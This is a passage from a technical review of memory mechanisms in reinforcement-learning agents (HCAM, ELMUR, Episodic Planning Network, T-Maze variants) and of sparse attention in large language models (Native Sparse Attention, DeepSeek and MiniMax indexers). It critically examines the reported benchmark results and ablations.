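Each score in the table is an average over only three training runs, and some of the runs differed widely. Transformer-XL's average of 82.2 per cent on hidden objects without delays has a standard deviation of 28.7 points. With three runs, this means two almost solved the task and the third was right about half the time. HCAM's advantage there may be mostly that it learns more reliably. The evidence is stronger for eight dances with long delays, where HCAM leads by 48 points and the standard deviations are 2.5 and 13.0.

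Shortly before publication, Lampinen and colleagues found that HCAM's ordinary attention window had been much longer than intended in the ballet and word-learning tasks. Correcting this barely changed the ballet results but lowered the word-learning ones, so they replaced the hardest word-learning tests in their main results with the somewhat easier ones in the table. The corrected agent beat chance on two of the three original tests.

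### Finding routes in unfamiliar streets

In all these tests, one past event contains the answer, but navigation can require an agent to combine several. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) introduced One-Shot StreetLearn, a navigation test built from Google Street View photographs. In each episode, the agent enters a new neighbourhood with five intersections. It sees a photograph of its current view and one of its goal, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Whenever it reaches the goal, the program moves it to a new starting point and gives it a new goal. It has 200 steps to reach as many goals as it can.

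A neighbourhood has about 380 possible pairs of start and goal, so the agent will rarely meet the same pair twice, and memorizing whole routes would not be enough. If it has walked from the bank to the square to the park, and later from the station to the square to the museum, it can get from the bank to the museum by joining the first half of the first walk to the second half of the second.

Ritter and colleagues argued that earlier agents with external memories failed at this because they added the retrieved entries together and passed the sum through a small network, which left too little room for computation. Their Episodic Planning Network instead lets the entries interact before the agent chooses an action. Each entry stores a transition, consisting of the previous view, the action and the view that followed. The network attaches the current goal to every entry and then updates all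 the entries B together:

B ← f(B + MHA(B))

MHA is multi-head attention among the entries, after a rescaling step, and f is a small network applied to each entry separately. The model repeats this update several times with the same weights. It adds the agent's current view only after the last repetition, and then chooses an action.

This order lets the network work backwards from the goal. In the example, a first update could mark the transition from the square to the museum as one step from the goal, and a second could mark the transition from the bank to the square as two steps away. An agent standing at the bank would then only need to repeat the action stored in the bank-to-square entry.

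Ritter and colleagues checked whether the trained network did something similar by freezing its weights and training a separate network to predict distances to the goal from the updated memory entries. The predictions became more accurate with each update, first near the goal and then further away. Agents with more updates also performed better, especially in larger neighbourhoods. This is fairly direct evidence that the network was planning, although it does not prove that the agent's policy used the distances.

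In a city that none of the agents had seen in training, the Episodic Planning Network reached 28.7 goals per episode. MERLIN and another agent with an external memory reached at most 14.5, and an LSTM reached 10.0. In the last third of each episode, when the agent had explored most of the neighbourhood, the Episodic Planning Network scored 88 per cent as much as a program that always took the shortest path. It did nearly as well in neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections. Because every memory entry attends to every other, the computation needed for an update grows with the square of the number of entries. A version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of entries achieved 92 per cent of the original's performance in a simpler game.

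Lampinen and colleagues then tested HCAM, which is not designed specifically for navigation. It reached 26.8 goals per episode, while Transformer-XL reached 19.9 even though its window covered the whole episode. Lampinen and colleagues reason that HCAM must also be planning nearly optimally, since it could hardly match the specialized network otherwise. In this task, an HCAM agent stores four-step chunks, so each entry includes several moves between places, and its four layers let it retrieve several times.

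The argument is plausible but indirect. Lampinen and colleagues did not look for a map of distances inside HCAM, and the total score also depends on how well an agent explores. They had only two runs, and HCAM learned more slowly than the Episodic Planning Network. The results do suggest that HCAM can combine memories of different walks, which the dance and hidden-object tasks don't require.

### Remembering for a million steps

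HCAM keeps every step of an episode, whereas *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a transformer with a fixed number of memory slots in each layer. The model processes an episode in segments. Within a segment, the vectors for the current steps attend to one another and then read the slots by cross-attention, in which the queries come from the steps and the keys and values come from the slots. At the end of the segment, each slot queries the steps and combines what it retrieves with its old content to produce a proposed update.

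Each layer then applies the update to just one slot. It fills empty slots first. When all are full, it chooses the slot that has gone longest without an update and blends the new content into it:

m ← λ m(new) + (1 − λ) m

A larger λ gives more weight to new information and less to old. After k such updates, (1 − λ)ᵏ of the original content remains. The other slots do not change, so adding slots or lengthening the segments slows the fading.

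In the T-Maze task, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must turn towards the goal it indicated when it reaches the far end. ELMUR trained on three segments of ten steps each, then succeeded every time in corridors up to a million steps long, which is 100,000 times the length of its attention window.

This seems to conflict with the formula for fading. In the T-Maze, ELMUR had two slots per layer, segments of ten steps and λ = 0.05. Once the slots are full, each one changes every 20 steps. Half of its original content is gone after 13.5 updates, or about 270 steps, because 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. After a million steps, each slot has had about 50,000 updates, and less than 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ of its original content remains.

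The network probably keeps rewriting the cue. The formula counts only what remains of the first write, but the proposed update starts from the slot's old content, and the steps it draws on have also read the memory. If the new content includes the cue, blending it with the old does not weaken the cue. But the copying must be extremely accurate. If the new content preserved 99.9 per cent of the cue at each update, only about 8 per cent would be left after 50,000 updates. The network has probably learned an update that corrects small errors and returns the slot to one of two stable states.

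A million steps is therefore an impressive test of stability, but the agent has to remember only which of two goals is correct, and even a tiny memory can hold that one bit. The robot tasks in MIKASA-Robo are more varied. The agent controls a simulated arm and sees the table through two cameras. It may have to touch a cube of the colour it saw earlier, or return an object to its original place.

| Task | ELMUR | Best other method |
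|---|---|---|
| Return a cube to its starting place | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Remember one of three colours | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Remember one of five colours | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Remember one of nine colours | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Cherepanov and colleagues report that ELMUR had the best success rate on 21 of the 23 tasks in which any method succeeded. That count seems to include near-ties, since ELMUR has the highest average on 18. Its total across all tasks was about 70 per cent higher than that of the next-best method, a transformer that carries memory vectors from one segment to the next.

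The gains are uneven, however. With five colours, a robot that touched a cube at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time, so ELMUR's 19 per cent success rate is no evidence of memory. Every method also failed completely on nine other tasks, in which the robot has to remember several colours instead of one.

On POPGym, a set of 48 puzzles and control problems with hidden information, ELMUR had or shared the top score on 24 tasks. By the published averages, it led alone on only nine, sometimes by a hundredth of a point. Its clearest win was on the hardest version of a task in which the agent must repeat the first item it saw. ELMUR scored 0.99 and the next-best method scored 0.42. Its total over all the tasks was 10.4, compared with 9.5 for the next-best method and 16.5 for the expert that had supplied the training examples. Random play beat ELMUR at all three difficulty levels of a version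 of Battleship.

Unlike the agents of Wayne and Lampinen, ELMUR learns by imitation, with a loss that compares its action at each step with an expert's. It trained on 6,000 successful runs of the T-Maze, and 1,000 for each robot task, from an expert that could see the full state. It did not have to explore, or to work out from a late reward which action had been right. In this respect its results are closer to those of a supervised test, and they do not show whether the same memory would learn well from reward.

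The slots seem to hold the right information. For the three-colour task, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a separate network to name the target colour from the contents of the memory. Before the first write, it was right about a third of the time, as expected by chance. By step 5, after the coloured cube had disappeared, it was always right when reading the first layer.

### Learning what to keep

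ELMUR chooses a slot by a fixed rule, but an agent can also learn this choice from reward. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025), an agent can store only k observations. At every step it chooses an action in the environment and an observation to remove from memory to make room for the next. In the T-Maze, it needs to store only two observations, the cue and the current view.

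Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if a learning method finds the best policy with a long enough window of recent observations, it can also do so with a much smaller memory of this kind. The memory must have room for the observations that matter, and the method must use unbiased estimates of the return. The proof also assumes a flexible enough policy, so training a real network can still fail.

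An agent with two memory slots, trained on a corridor of 16 steps, solved a corridor of a million steps every time, whether its policy used a simple feed-forward network, an LSTM or a transformer. Agents with a window of the last 16 observations failed in the long corridor.

A longer corridor makes the test only a little harder. Once the agent has the cue and a view of the grey corridor in memory, it faces the same choice at every step, between dropping the cue and dropping a grey view. An agent that reliably drops a grey view will keep the cue however long the corridor is. A corridor whose appearance kept changing would be a harder test.

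The same method also worked in other settings. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target that was visible for only two steps out of every 50. An agent that could store four observations did better than one that had all of the last 50. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a Rubik's cube, where the agent sees one face at a time. Again, the agent that chose which observations to keep outperformed one that stored the same number but always dropped the oldest.

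These results qualify Wayne and colleagues' conclusion that reward is too indirect to teach an agent what to store. Here the agent stores its observations unchanged and learns only which ones to discard, so it does not also have to learn a good encoding. Reward can evidently teach an agent what to keep when few observations matter and memory has few places. The card game, by contrast, requires an agent to keep many pictures and their positions, and to encode them well enough to recognize a match.

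Work on robots suggests that reconstruction is also an imperfect guide to how useful a memory is. *Remember what you did?* (2026) trains a compressed memory of a robot's past actions. The memory that was best at reconstruction was not the one that helped the robot most. Training the memory together with the policy worked better than training it first and then freezing it. The memory helped more as more of the relevant state was hidden, and did no harm when the current picture showed everything the robot needed. Without the memory, extra demonstrations helped little, because the robot still could not distinguish between situations that looked identical.

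*Mem4Act* (2026) adds a learned memory to a large pretrained robot policy and trains a single policy on all its tasks, whereas many earlier systems needed a separate policy for each task. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) extends the robot tests to 90 tasks with written instructions, lasting from 25 to 2,160 steps. On 14 of these tasks, a pretrained policy without a memory succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts. This gives later agents a baseline, though a better policy without memory might score higher. Language-model agents can also learn to save information. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a trained coding agent wrote 337 notes for itself and read 329 of them back after its context had been replaced exactly once.

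Most of these tests measure whether an agent retains facts, not whether it replaces outdated ones. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) combines an LSTM with a memory in which the agent learns which slot to overwrite. In the paper's mazes, later symbols can reverse, cancel or reset the meaning of an earlier cue, so an agent that remembers only the cue will go the wrong way. In one maze with image inputs, the agent with this memory had a higher average success rate than an LSTM alone in eight of ten configurations.

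## Ablations and diagnostic tasks: what causes the gains

HCAM beat Transformer-XL on the dance, hidden-object and word-learning tasks, but the two differ in several ways. HCAM has extra attention blocks, groups the past into chunks, reads only some of those chunks and can reach back to the start of the episode. Lampinen and colleagues changed parts of the agents and repeated some of the tests to find out which differences matter.

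### Rival explanations for HCAM's scores

Despite its extra attention blocks, HCAM has about 20 per cent fewer parameters than the Transformer-XL agent, because it leaves out that agent's gates. Lampinen and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL agents that were twice as wide or had eight layers instead of four, but neither matched HCAM at learning words, the only task on which they made this comparison. Removing Transformer-XL's gates did not close the gap either.

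HCAM might also benefit just from reading fewer steps, since a softmax over hundreds of steps dilutes the best match. To test this, the researchers limited Transformer-XL to the 16 best-matching steps. This version did about as well on the dances as the ordinary Transformer-XL, and so worse than HCAM. It failed to learn the word task, even when it could read 32 steps.

This comparison is uneven, because HCAM normally opens 8 or 16 chunks (the paper gives both figures for the ballet), or hundreds of steps in total. But HCAM also learned the ballet fairly well when it opened only one chunk per layer, or 32 steps, so the grouping seems to matter more than the number of steps. HCAM only has to find the right chunk, whereas an agent that retrieves steps individually has to rank most of a dance's 16 steps above those of other dances, which contain many of the same moves.

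HCAM's gains on the ballet task might have come from chunks that happened to line up with the dances. A dance and the pause after it last 32 steps with short delays and 64 with long ones, which is exactly one or two chunks. If the first dance starts at a chunk boundary, no dance is split. However, HCAM also performed well with other chunk sizes, including 12 steps, which is too short to hold a whole dance. At that size, each layer also read fewer steps than Transformer-XL could attend to.

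The number of chunks HCAM needed to open depended on the task. With no delays, it could find hidden objects by opening one, but with 30-second delays it needed at least four. Long delays fill the memory with chunks in which nothing happens, and the right chunk's averaged summary may not be distinctive enough to rank it first. Lampinen and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the figure of four is approximate.

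Without the reconstruction loss, HCAM stayed close to chance on the dances and did even worse in word learning. But the Transformer-XL and LSTM agents were trained with the same loss, so the loss cannot explain why HCAM outperformed them. HCAM's scores are evidence for its memory combined with this loss, not for the memory alone.

Reviewers of the paper asked whether Transformer-XL had simply been given poor settings. In response, Lampinen and colleagues tried three learning rates and two strengths of the bonus that encourages an agent to vary its actions. They ran each combination twice, for 12 runs per memory on each task.

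| Result of the sweep | HCAM | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Ballet: best runs on eight dances with long delays | 80–90% | 25–35% |
| Word learning: runs that learned the training tasks well | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

On the ballet task, seven of the 12 Transformer-XL runs did not beat chance even with two dances, while HCAM beat chance on eight dances with every combination of settings. A few Transformer-XL runs generalized somewhat to harder word tasks, but three new runs with the best of these settings did not. Three new HCAM runs generalized, though with lower scores than in the original experiments. HCAM's advantage therefore comes partly from being easier to train, and poor settings are unlikely to explain all of Transformer-XL's difficulty with the dances.

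### The error in HCAM's attention window

A configuration error gave HCAM a longer ordinary attention window than intended, and this affects these ablations more than the main scores. A longer window lets an agent attend to recent events without using its chunk memory. Lampinen and colleagues corrected the main results but not most of the supplementary ones.

| Results | Status |
|---|---|
| Main scores on dances, new words and a colour-matching task | Revised after the correction |
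| Hidden objects, street navigation and paired associative inference | Not among the tasks with the error |
| Supplementary tests on word learning | Longer window |
| Supplementary tests on dances | Mostly the longer window |

This probably matters little for the dances, because the correction barely changed the main scores. The word-learning ablations are weaker evidence, because the larger Transformer-XL agents were tested only on words and compared only with an HCAM agent that had the longer window. The corrected HCAM still beat the ordinary Transformer-XL, but its margin over the larger ones is unknown. The sparse Transformer-XL's failure to learn words is still a valid result, because it does not depend on HCAM's window.

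The researchers also ran the chunk-size tests before fixing a separate, minor fault in how HCAM wrote to its memory. Many of the supplementary comparisons used only two runs per condition.

### What attention weights can show

Lampinen and colleagues also examined what HCAM read when it recalled a word across episodes. They ran 100 sequences of four episodes, each with one distractor task. The first three episodes each ended with a test on a word from that episode, but the fourth ended with a test on a word from the first episode. The agent answered this last test correctly in 93 sequences.

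In those 93, the researchers measured how much attention the agent gave to the first chunk from the first episode. They compared the final test, when this chunk was relevant, with the third test, when it was not. All four layers gave it more weight in the final test. The agent's attention therefore depended on the question, and the difference did not come from a fixed bias toward early memories.

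This does not prove that reading the chunk caused the right answer. A layer can attend to a chunk but pass on little that later layers use, and the answer may reach the policy by another route. The analysis left out the seven wrong answers. If the agent had attended to the right chunk just as strongly in those cases, the problem would be how it used the memory, not the search. The agent also had the longer window. Its 93 per cent is higher than the corrected agent's 82.8 per cent on a version of the test without distractors.

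A stronger test would remove the relevant chunk, or replace it with one from another episode, and see whether the agent's choice changed. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin and colleagues did something similar with an agent that combines an LSTM with an external memory. Its policy receives a mixture of the LSTM's state h and the vector r that it reads from memory:

z = g ∘ r + (1 − g) ∘ h

The agent normally computes a separate gate value for each position in the vectors. The researchers froze the trained weights and replaced the whole gate with a constant.

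| Gate | Maze in which a symbol can reverse the cue | Maze with three kinds of symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| g = 0, LSTM state only | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| g = 0.5, equal mixture | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| g = 1, memory only | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Removing the memory read lowered the success rate, so the policy was using it. But the agent still succeeded most of the time without it, which suggests that the LSTM also carried much of the information. The equal mixture in the third row lowered the success rate more than removing the read did, even though it keeps the memory's contribution. The policy had never trained with a constant gate, so part of every drop may come from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

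### Remembering an event and crediting an action

An agent can fail a long task because it forgets an observation or because it never learns which early action paid off. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a separate length for each problem. Memory length is how far back an agent has to look to act well. Credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps n after which the best action a* has brought more expected reward than any worse action a′:

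Gₙ(h, a*) > Gₙ(h, a′)

Here h is the history so far and Gₙ is the expected reward over the next n steps. A task's length is the largest n that arises while an agent follows the best policy. If several policies tie for best, the task's length is the smallest value any of them gives.

Ni and colleagues built two versions of the T-Maze to separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue at its starting point and loses a little reward whenever it falls behind a steady walk towards the junction. It may have to remember the cue for 1,500 steps, but every mistake is penalized immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to see it brings no benefit until the agent turns at the junction, so both lengths equal the length of the episode.

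One study compared an LSTM with a transformer, training each from reward alone and running each test ten times. Two further tasks use images. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples, and then must choose the matching colour from three. In Key-to-Door, it must pick up a key long before it reaches the door.

| Task | Main difficulty | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
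| Passive T-Maze | Memory | Solved up to 1,500 steps | Faltered from 250 steps |
| Passive Visual Match | Memory | Close to guessing at long delays | Slightly worse |
| Active T-Maze | Both | Failed at 250 steps | Failed at 250 steps |
| Key-to-Door | Credit assignment | Struggled at 250 steps | Struggled at 250 steps |

The transformer helped with credit assignment over medium delays of around 100 steps, and a second layer helped further. Four layers were no better than two, and extra layers did not solve the long versions. In the active maze, the transformer agents could reach the junction, and their results in the passive maze showed that they could remember a cue for long enough. Ni and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to credit assignment.

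In the 1,500-step result, the transformer's window covered the whole episode, so this is short-term memory by the measure in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*. The result shows that attention can pick out one observation among 1,500, but not that an agent can retrieve an observation that has left its window.

The definition of credit assignment also covers only the agent's actions, not what it stores. In the passive maze, an LSTM still has to learn to protect the cue from hundreds of later updates, using an error that appears only at the end. A transformer with a full window avoids this problem because it keeps every step, which may explain much of its advantage.

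Transformers did not help on every task. Ni and colleagues also tested them on tasks with simulated robots whose positions or velocities were hidden, where the agent needed only its last few observations. On most of these tasks, the transformer needed more experience than the LSTM to reach the same performance.

Ni and colleagues estimate that the hardest ballet requires at least 464 steps of memory, from eight 16-step dances and seven 48-step pauses. Its credit assignment length is short, because the agent can act only after the last dance and soon receives its reward. HCAM's score on this task is therefore evidence of good recall, not of better credit assignment. HCAM also scored 97.0 per cent on a three-dimensional version of Passive Visual Match. Ni and colleagues' transformers did little better than guessing on a flat grid version. HCAM had the reconstruction loss and the transformers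 did not, which may explain the gap, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Lampinen and colleagues did not test HCAM on the active version, in which the agent first has to open a door to see the colour.

### When an old cue becomes wrong

HCAM's tests reward an agent for keeping information. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin and colleagues test whether agents can replace old information with new. Their Endless T-Maze joins several corridors end to end. Each begins with a new cue, left or right, which disappears after one step and applies only to the next junction. An agent that guesses at each junction would get through three corridors about one time in eight, and ten about once in a thousand.

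The agents include an LSTM, a gated Transformer-XL and two structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory stores traces that fade over time, while Stable Hadamard Memory learns to strengthen or weaken the entries of a matrix. The follow-up paper, *ALER*, adds the differentiable neural computer and S5, a recurrent model with a linear state update. The table gives success rates when corridor lengths vary randomly up to ten steps.

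| Agent | One corridor | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gated Transformer-XL | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both structured memories could retain one cue but failed when they had to replace it. The results for gated Transformer-XL and the differentiable neural computer are less informative because these models also failed with a single corridor, where they didn't need to replace a cue. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that gated Transformer-XL trained unstably because it rarely received a large reward. It succeeded every time on another simple task that gave more frequent feedback.

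Randomizing the corridor lengths made a big difference. When all corridors had the same length, Fast and Forgetful Memory succeeded every time in seven of eight configurations, slightly better than the LSTM. It had apparently learned a rule that relied on the regular timing.

The LSTM also did poorly on corridors longer than those it was trained on. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained agents on ten corridors of ten steps and then lengthened the corridors. The LSTM's success rate fell below one half at 20 steps and to zero at 30, while the agent that combined an LSTM with an external memory succeeded every time at 30.

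### Do the LSTM's gates explain its success?

An LSTM can erase as well as add. At each step it multiplies its stored quantity c by a forget gate f, then adds new content x scaled by an input gate i:

c ← f c + i x

Suppose +1 stands for left and −1 for right, and the cue changes from left to right. If both gates are 1, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, which stands for neither direction. If f is 0 and i is 1, the result is −1, the new cue. Each gate depends on the current input, so the network can learn to erase only when a cue appears.

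Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the LSTM with two other recurrent networks, using corridors of fixed length. A plain recurrent network, which has no gates, succeeded in only a few settings. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has two gates compared with the LSTM's three, worked when the number of corridors changed and for some changes in their length. The LSTM performed best on new lengths. The researchers conclude that gates are important and that adaptive forgetting helps an agent rewrite its memory.

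The ablation supports the first conclusion better than the second. It replaces whole networks, which differ in more than how they forget, and a GRU can also learn when to forget. Holding the LSTM's forget gate constant during training would test the second conclusion more directly.

S5's success is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent needs a forget gate. Its state decays at learned rates that do not depend on the input. This can be enough in the Endless T-Maze, where the newest cue is always the right one. Suppose every stored cue keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each step, and corridors are ten steps long. The previous cue then has 0.35 times the strength of the current one, the cue before that has 0.12 times, and all the old cues together have at most 0.54 times. Adding up the cues therefore gives the right direction even if every old cue points the other way. The maze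 tests whether an agent can make the newest cue outweigh the older ones, which does not always require erasing a particular memory.

The training settings complicate the comparison further. Each agent trained on 2 million steps of experience, but the published batch sizes imply roughly 39,000 weight updates for the LSTM, 2,900 for gated Transformer-XL and 1,500 for each structured memory. The LSTM also received a bonus for varied actions that was 100 times as strong as the others' initial bonus. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately, so these settings may have suited each one, but the scores still depend on the training as well as the memory.

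Their other test, Color-Cubes, requires selective replacement. An agent on a five-by-five grid has to visit three coloured cubes in turn, while cubes that are not the current target sometimes jump to new positions. The agent sees the colours only at certain moments, and in the hardest version it sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours. It then has to work out which cube moved and update only that cube's entry in memory.

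Every agent scored zero on the medium and hard versions, so these scores don't show which memory works best or whether memory was the obstacle. The agents may not have learned to move around the grid and choose the right cube, and even the LSTM succeeded only 52 per cent of the time with a single cube. A control agent that always saw the colours would help distinguish these problems from a memory failure, but the paper does not report one.

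### Why the LSTM comes last in one set of tests and first in another

The LSTM usually ranked last in HCAM's tests and performed close to chance on the hidden objects, but it ranked first among the agents in the original rewriting benchmark. The two sets of tests differ in almost everything that could affect the ranking.

| | HCAM's dances, objects and words | Endless T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Images, and text in some phases | Three numbers |
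| What to remember | Details of several events | One cue, left or right |
| Older information | Often needed | Misleading |
| Main reward | At the end | At every junction |
| Training | Up to billions of steps | 2 million steps |
| Extra loss | Reconstruction | None |

The most important difference is probably whether the agent has to keep old information. In the ballet, any of the eight dances may turn out to matter, so an LSTM has to preserve them all through later updates to its single state. In the Endless T-Maze, the agent only ever needs the current cue, so it helps that new information easily displaces old in an LSTM.

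The amount of information explains less. Recording which of 13 possible dances each of eight dancers performed takes about 26 bits if no two share a dance, compared with one bit for a cue. But the LSTM also failed on the hidden objects, where the pairings take fewer than three bits. It had to extract those few bits from moving images and learn from a reward that came much later. The reconstruction loss may have made this harder, because the LSTM's state had to carry the details of each new image as well as the old pairings. Lampinen and colleagues did not test that possibility.

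Other work suggests that recurrent networks often do well when agents need only short histories. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow (2025)*, which used contexts of 160 steps, LSTMs scored highest and transformers slightly lower, although the alternatives to LSTMs might have improved with more tuning. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability (2025)* found that replacing a GRU with a transformer lowered performance in every case it tested. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning (2026)* says transformers have had less impact on reinforcement learning than on supervised learning, and points to their lack of recurrence and the computation that attention requires.

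The ranking can also change between experiments by the same research group. Shchendrigin and colleagues later searched again for good settings and tested mazes in which symbols reverse or restore the meaning of a cue. Gated Transformer-XL succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on four of the five versions and 92 per cent on the fifth. The LSTM scored between 78 and 84 per cent on four versions and 100 per cent on the remaining one. Gated Transformer-XL's poor result in the Endless T-Maze therefore did not reflect a general inability to update what it remembers.

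These tests did not include HCAM or ELMUR, although both papers cite them. HCAM never erases a chunk, so after several corridors its memory would hold contradictory cues, and it would have to learn to prefer the latest. In short corridors it might not need its chunk memory, because the latest cue could still be inside its ordinary attention window. In its own T-Maze, ELMUR changed its slots only gradually, which may suit a permanent cue better than one that changes every few steps. A fair comparison would require training both models and an LSTM in the same way, on corridors longer than the two models' attention windows, with some cues that stay valid and others that do not.

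## Large language models: selecting blocks of context and looking up learned keys

A language model learns to predict each token of its training text from the tokens before it, and it gets feedback on every prediction. It therefore has far more chances to learn which parts of the past matter than an agent in the box task, which gets one reward per episode. The models in this section are also much larger, with billions of parameters, and train on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Few groups besides the developers can afford to train two such models that differ only in their memory, so most of the comparisons come from the companies that designed the methods.

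In 2026, a transformer's attention window can hold a million tokens, but reading them all is slow. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, estimate that with 64,000 tokens in the context, attention takes 70 to 80 per cent of the time needed to generate the next token. Developers therefore search the window in stages to reduce this time, whereas HCAM also searches events that have left the window.

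### Native Sparse Attention

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, designed a layer that reads the context in three ways for each new token:

1. The layer groups earlier tokens into blocks of 32, starting a new block every 16 tokens so that neighbours overlap. A small learned network compresses each block into one summary key and one summary value, and the query reads these summaries with an ordinary softmax.
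2. The layer reuses the weights from that read to score larger blocks of 64 tokens. It selects 16 of them, always including the first block of the text and the two most recent, and attends to every token inside.
3. The layer attends directly to the last 512 tokens.

It then adds the three results o, each scaled by a learned gate g between 0 and 1:

o = g₁ o(summaries) + g₂ o(selected blocks) + g₃ o(local window)

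With 65,536 tokens in the context, the layer reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens (16 blocks of 64) and 512 recent tokens, for a total of 5,632 entries. Full attention would read 11.6 times as many. Because there is one summary for about every 16 tokens of context, the reduction can never exceed a factor of 16.

The second step closely resembles HCAM's recall, but HCAM's summaries are plain averages that receive no gradient. In Native Sparse Attention, no gradient passes through the selection either, but every summary also contributes to the output through the first read, so the gradient can still improve the summary of a relevant block that ranks just outside the top 16. The model also gets a rough version of every block it doesn't select. Like HCAM, the method doesn't reduce storage.

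Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, one with full attention and one with their method.

| Test | Full attention | Native Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general tests | 0.443 | 0.456 |
| LongBench, average over long texts | 0.437 | 0.469 |
| HotpotQA, part of LongBench | 0.350 | 0.437 |
| 2Wiki, part of LongBench | 0.305 | 0.356 |
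| AIME 2024 mathematics, up to 8,192 tokens per answer | 0.046 | 0.121 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, up to 16,384 tokens per answer | 0.092 | 0.146 |

The sparse model also found a planted sentence at every position tested in a text of 64,000 tokens. HotpotQA and 2Wiki are meant to require facts from several documents, but Chen and Durrett had shown that models can answer many HotpotQA questions one sentence at a time, so the gain there could come from better retrieval of single passages. Both models score low in mathematics, solving roughly three and four problems out of 30 with the longer limit.

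Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model can do better by reading less because selection filters out noise. One of their controls counts against the simplest version of this idea. When they let each query in the full-attention model use only its best-matching tokens, the LongBench score fell from 0.437 to 0.423, so discarding weak matches did not help a model that had trained with all of them. The gain probably comes from training with selection from the start, or from the extra parts of the layer, such as the compression network and the gates, but the comparison doesn't separate these.

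At 64,000 tokens, the sparse layer ran 9 times faster than full attention in the forward pass of training and 6 times faster in the backward pass. Yuan and colleagues also give an 11.6-fold speedup for generating text, but they calculated it from the number of entries the chip has to load.

### Scoring blocks by their average or their best token

Mixture of Block Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in 2025, scores each block by the average of its keys, much like HCAM's summary key. A single relevant token can therefore have little effect on the score, especially in a large block.

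In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of this search. It predicts that quality depends on how well the average keys separate relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. They improved the separation by making the blocks smaller and by mixing each key with its neighbours, so that a relevant token raises the scores of the tokens around it. Language models trained from scratch with these changes matched full attention. Small blocks run slowly on graphics chips, so the researchers also wrote a faster program to process them.

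*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses a small extra attention head to score every token, and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token instead of an average. One highly relevant token therefore gives its block a high score, however large the block. The drawback is that the search has to compare the query with every token, though each comparison takes little computation.

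DeepSeek went further and stopped using blocks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an indexer that scores each earlier token s for the current token t and keeps the best 2,048:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small heads, each with its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ. The main attention then reads 1.6 per cent of the tokens in a context of 131,072. The indexer still scans every token, so the total computation for a text grows with the square of its length, but with a much smaller constant factor.

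Top-k selection gives no gradient, so both companies train the search to imitate attention. DeepSeek started with a model that used full attention, froze everything except the indexer, and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict where the main attention put its weight. It then switched to sparse reading and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. Full attention provides labels that an agent learning from reward lacks, but the indexer can only learn to find what full attention would have used.

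Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar extra loss in a smaller model and got worse results than with Native Sparse Attention. Their version scored each block by a single representative key, while the later methods score individual tokens and train the search in advance. Either difference may explain the later success.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the model's previous version, which used full attention. The sparse version scored four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long documents, but it had also received the additional training, so the gain may not be due to sparse attention.

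In MiniMax's cleaner comparison, Lai and colleagues trained three models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, artificial tasks in texts of 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
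| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |

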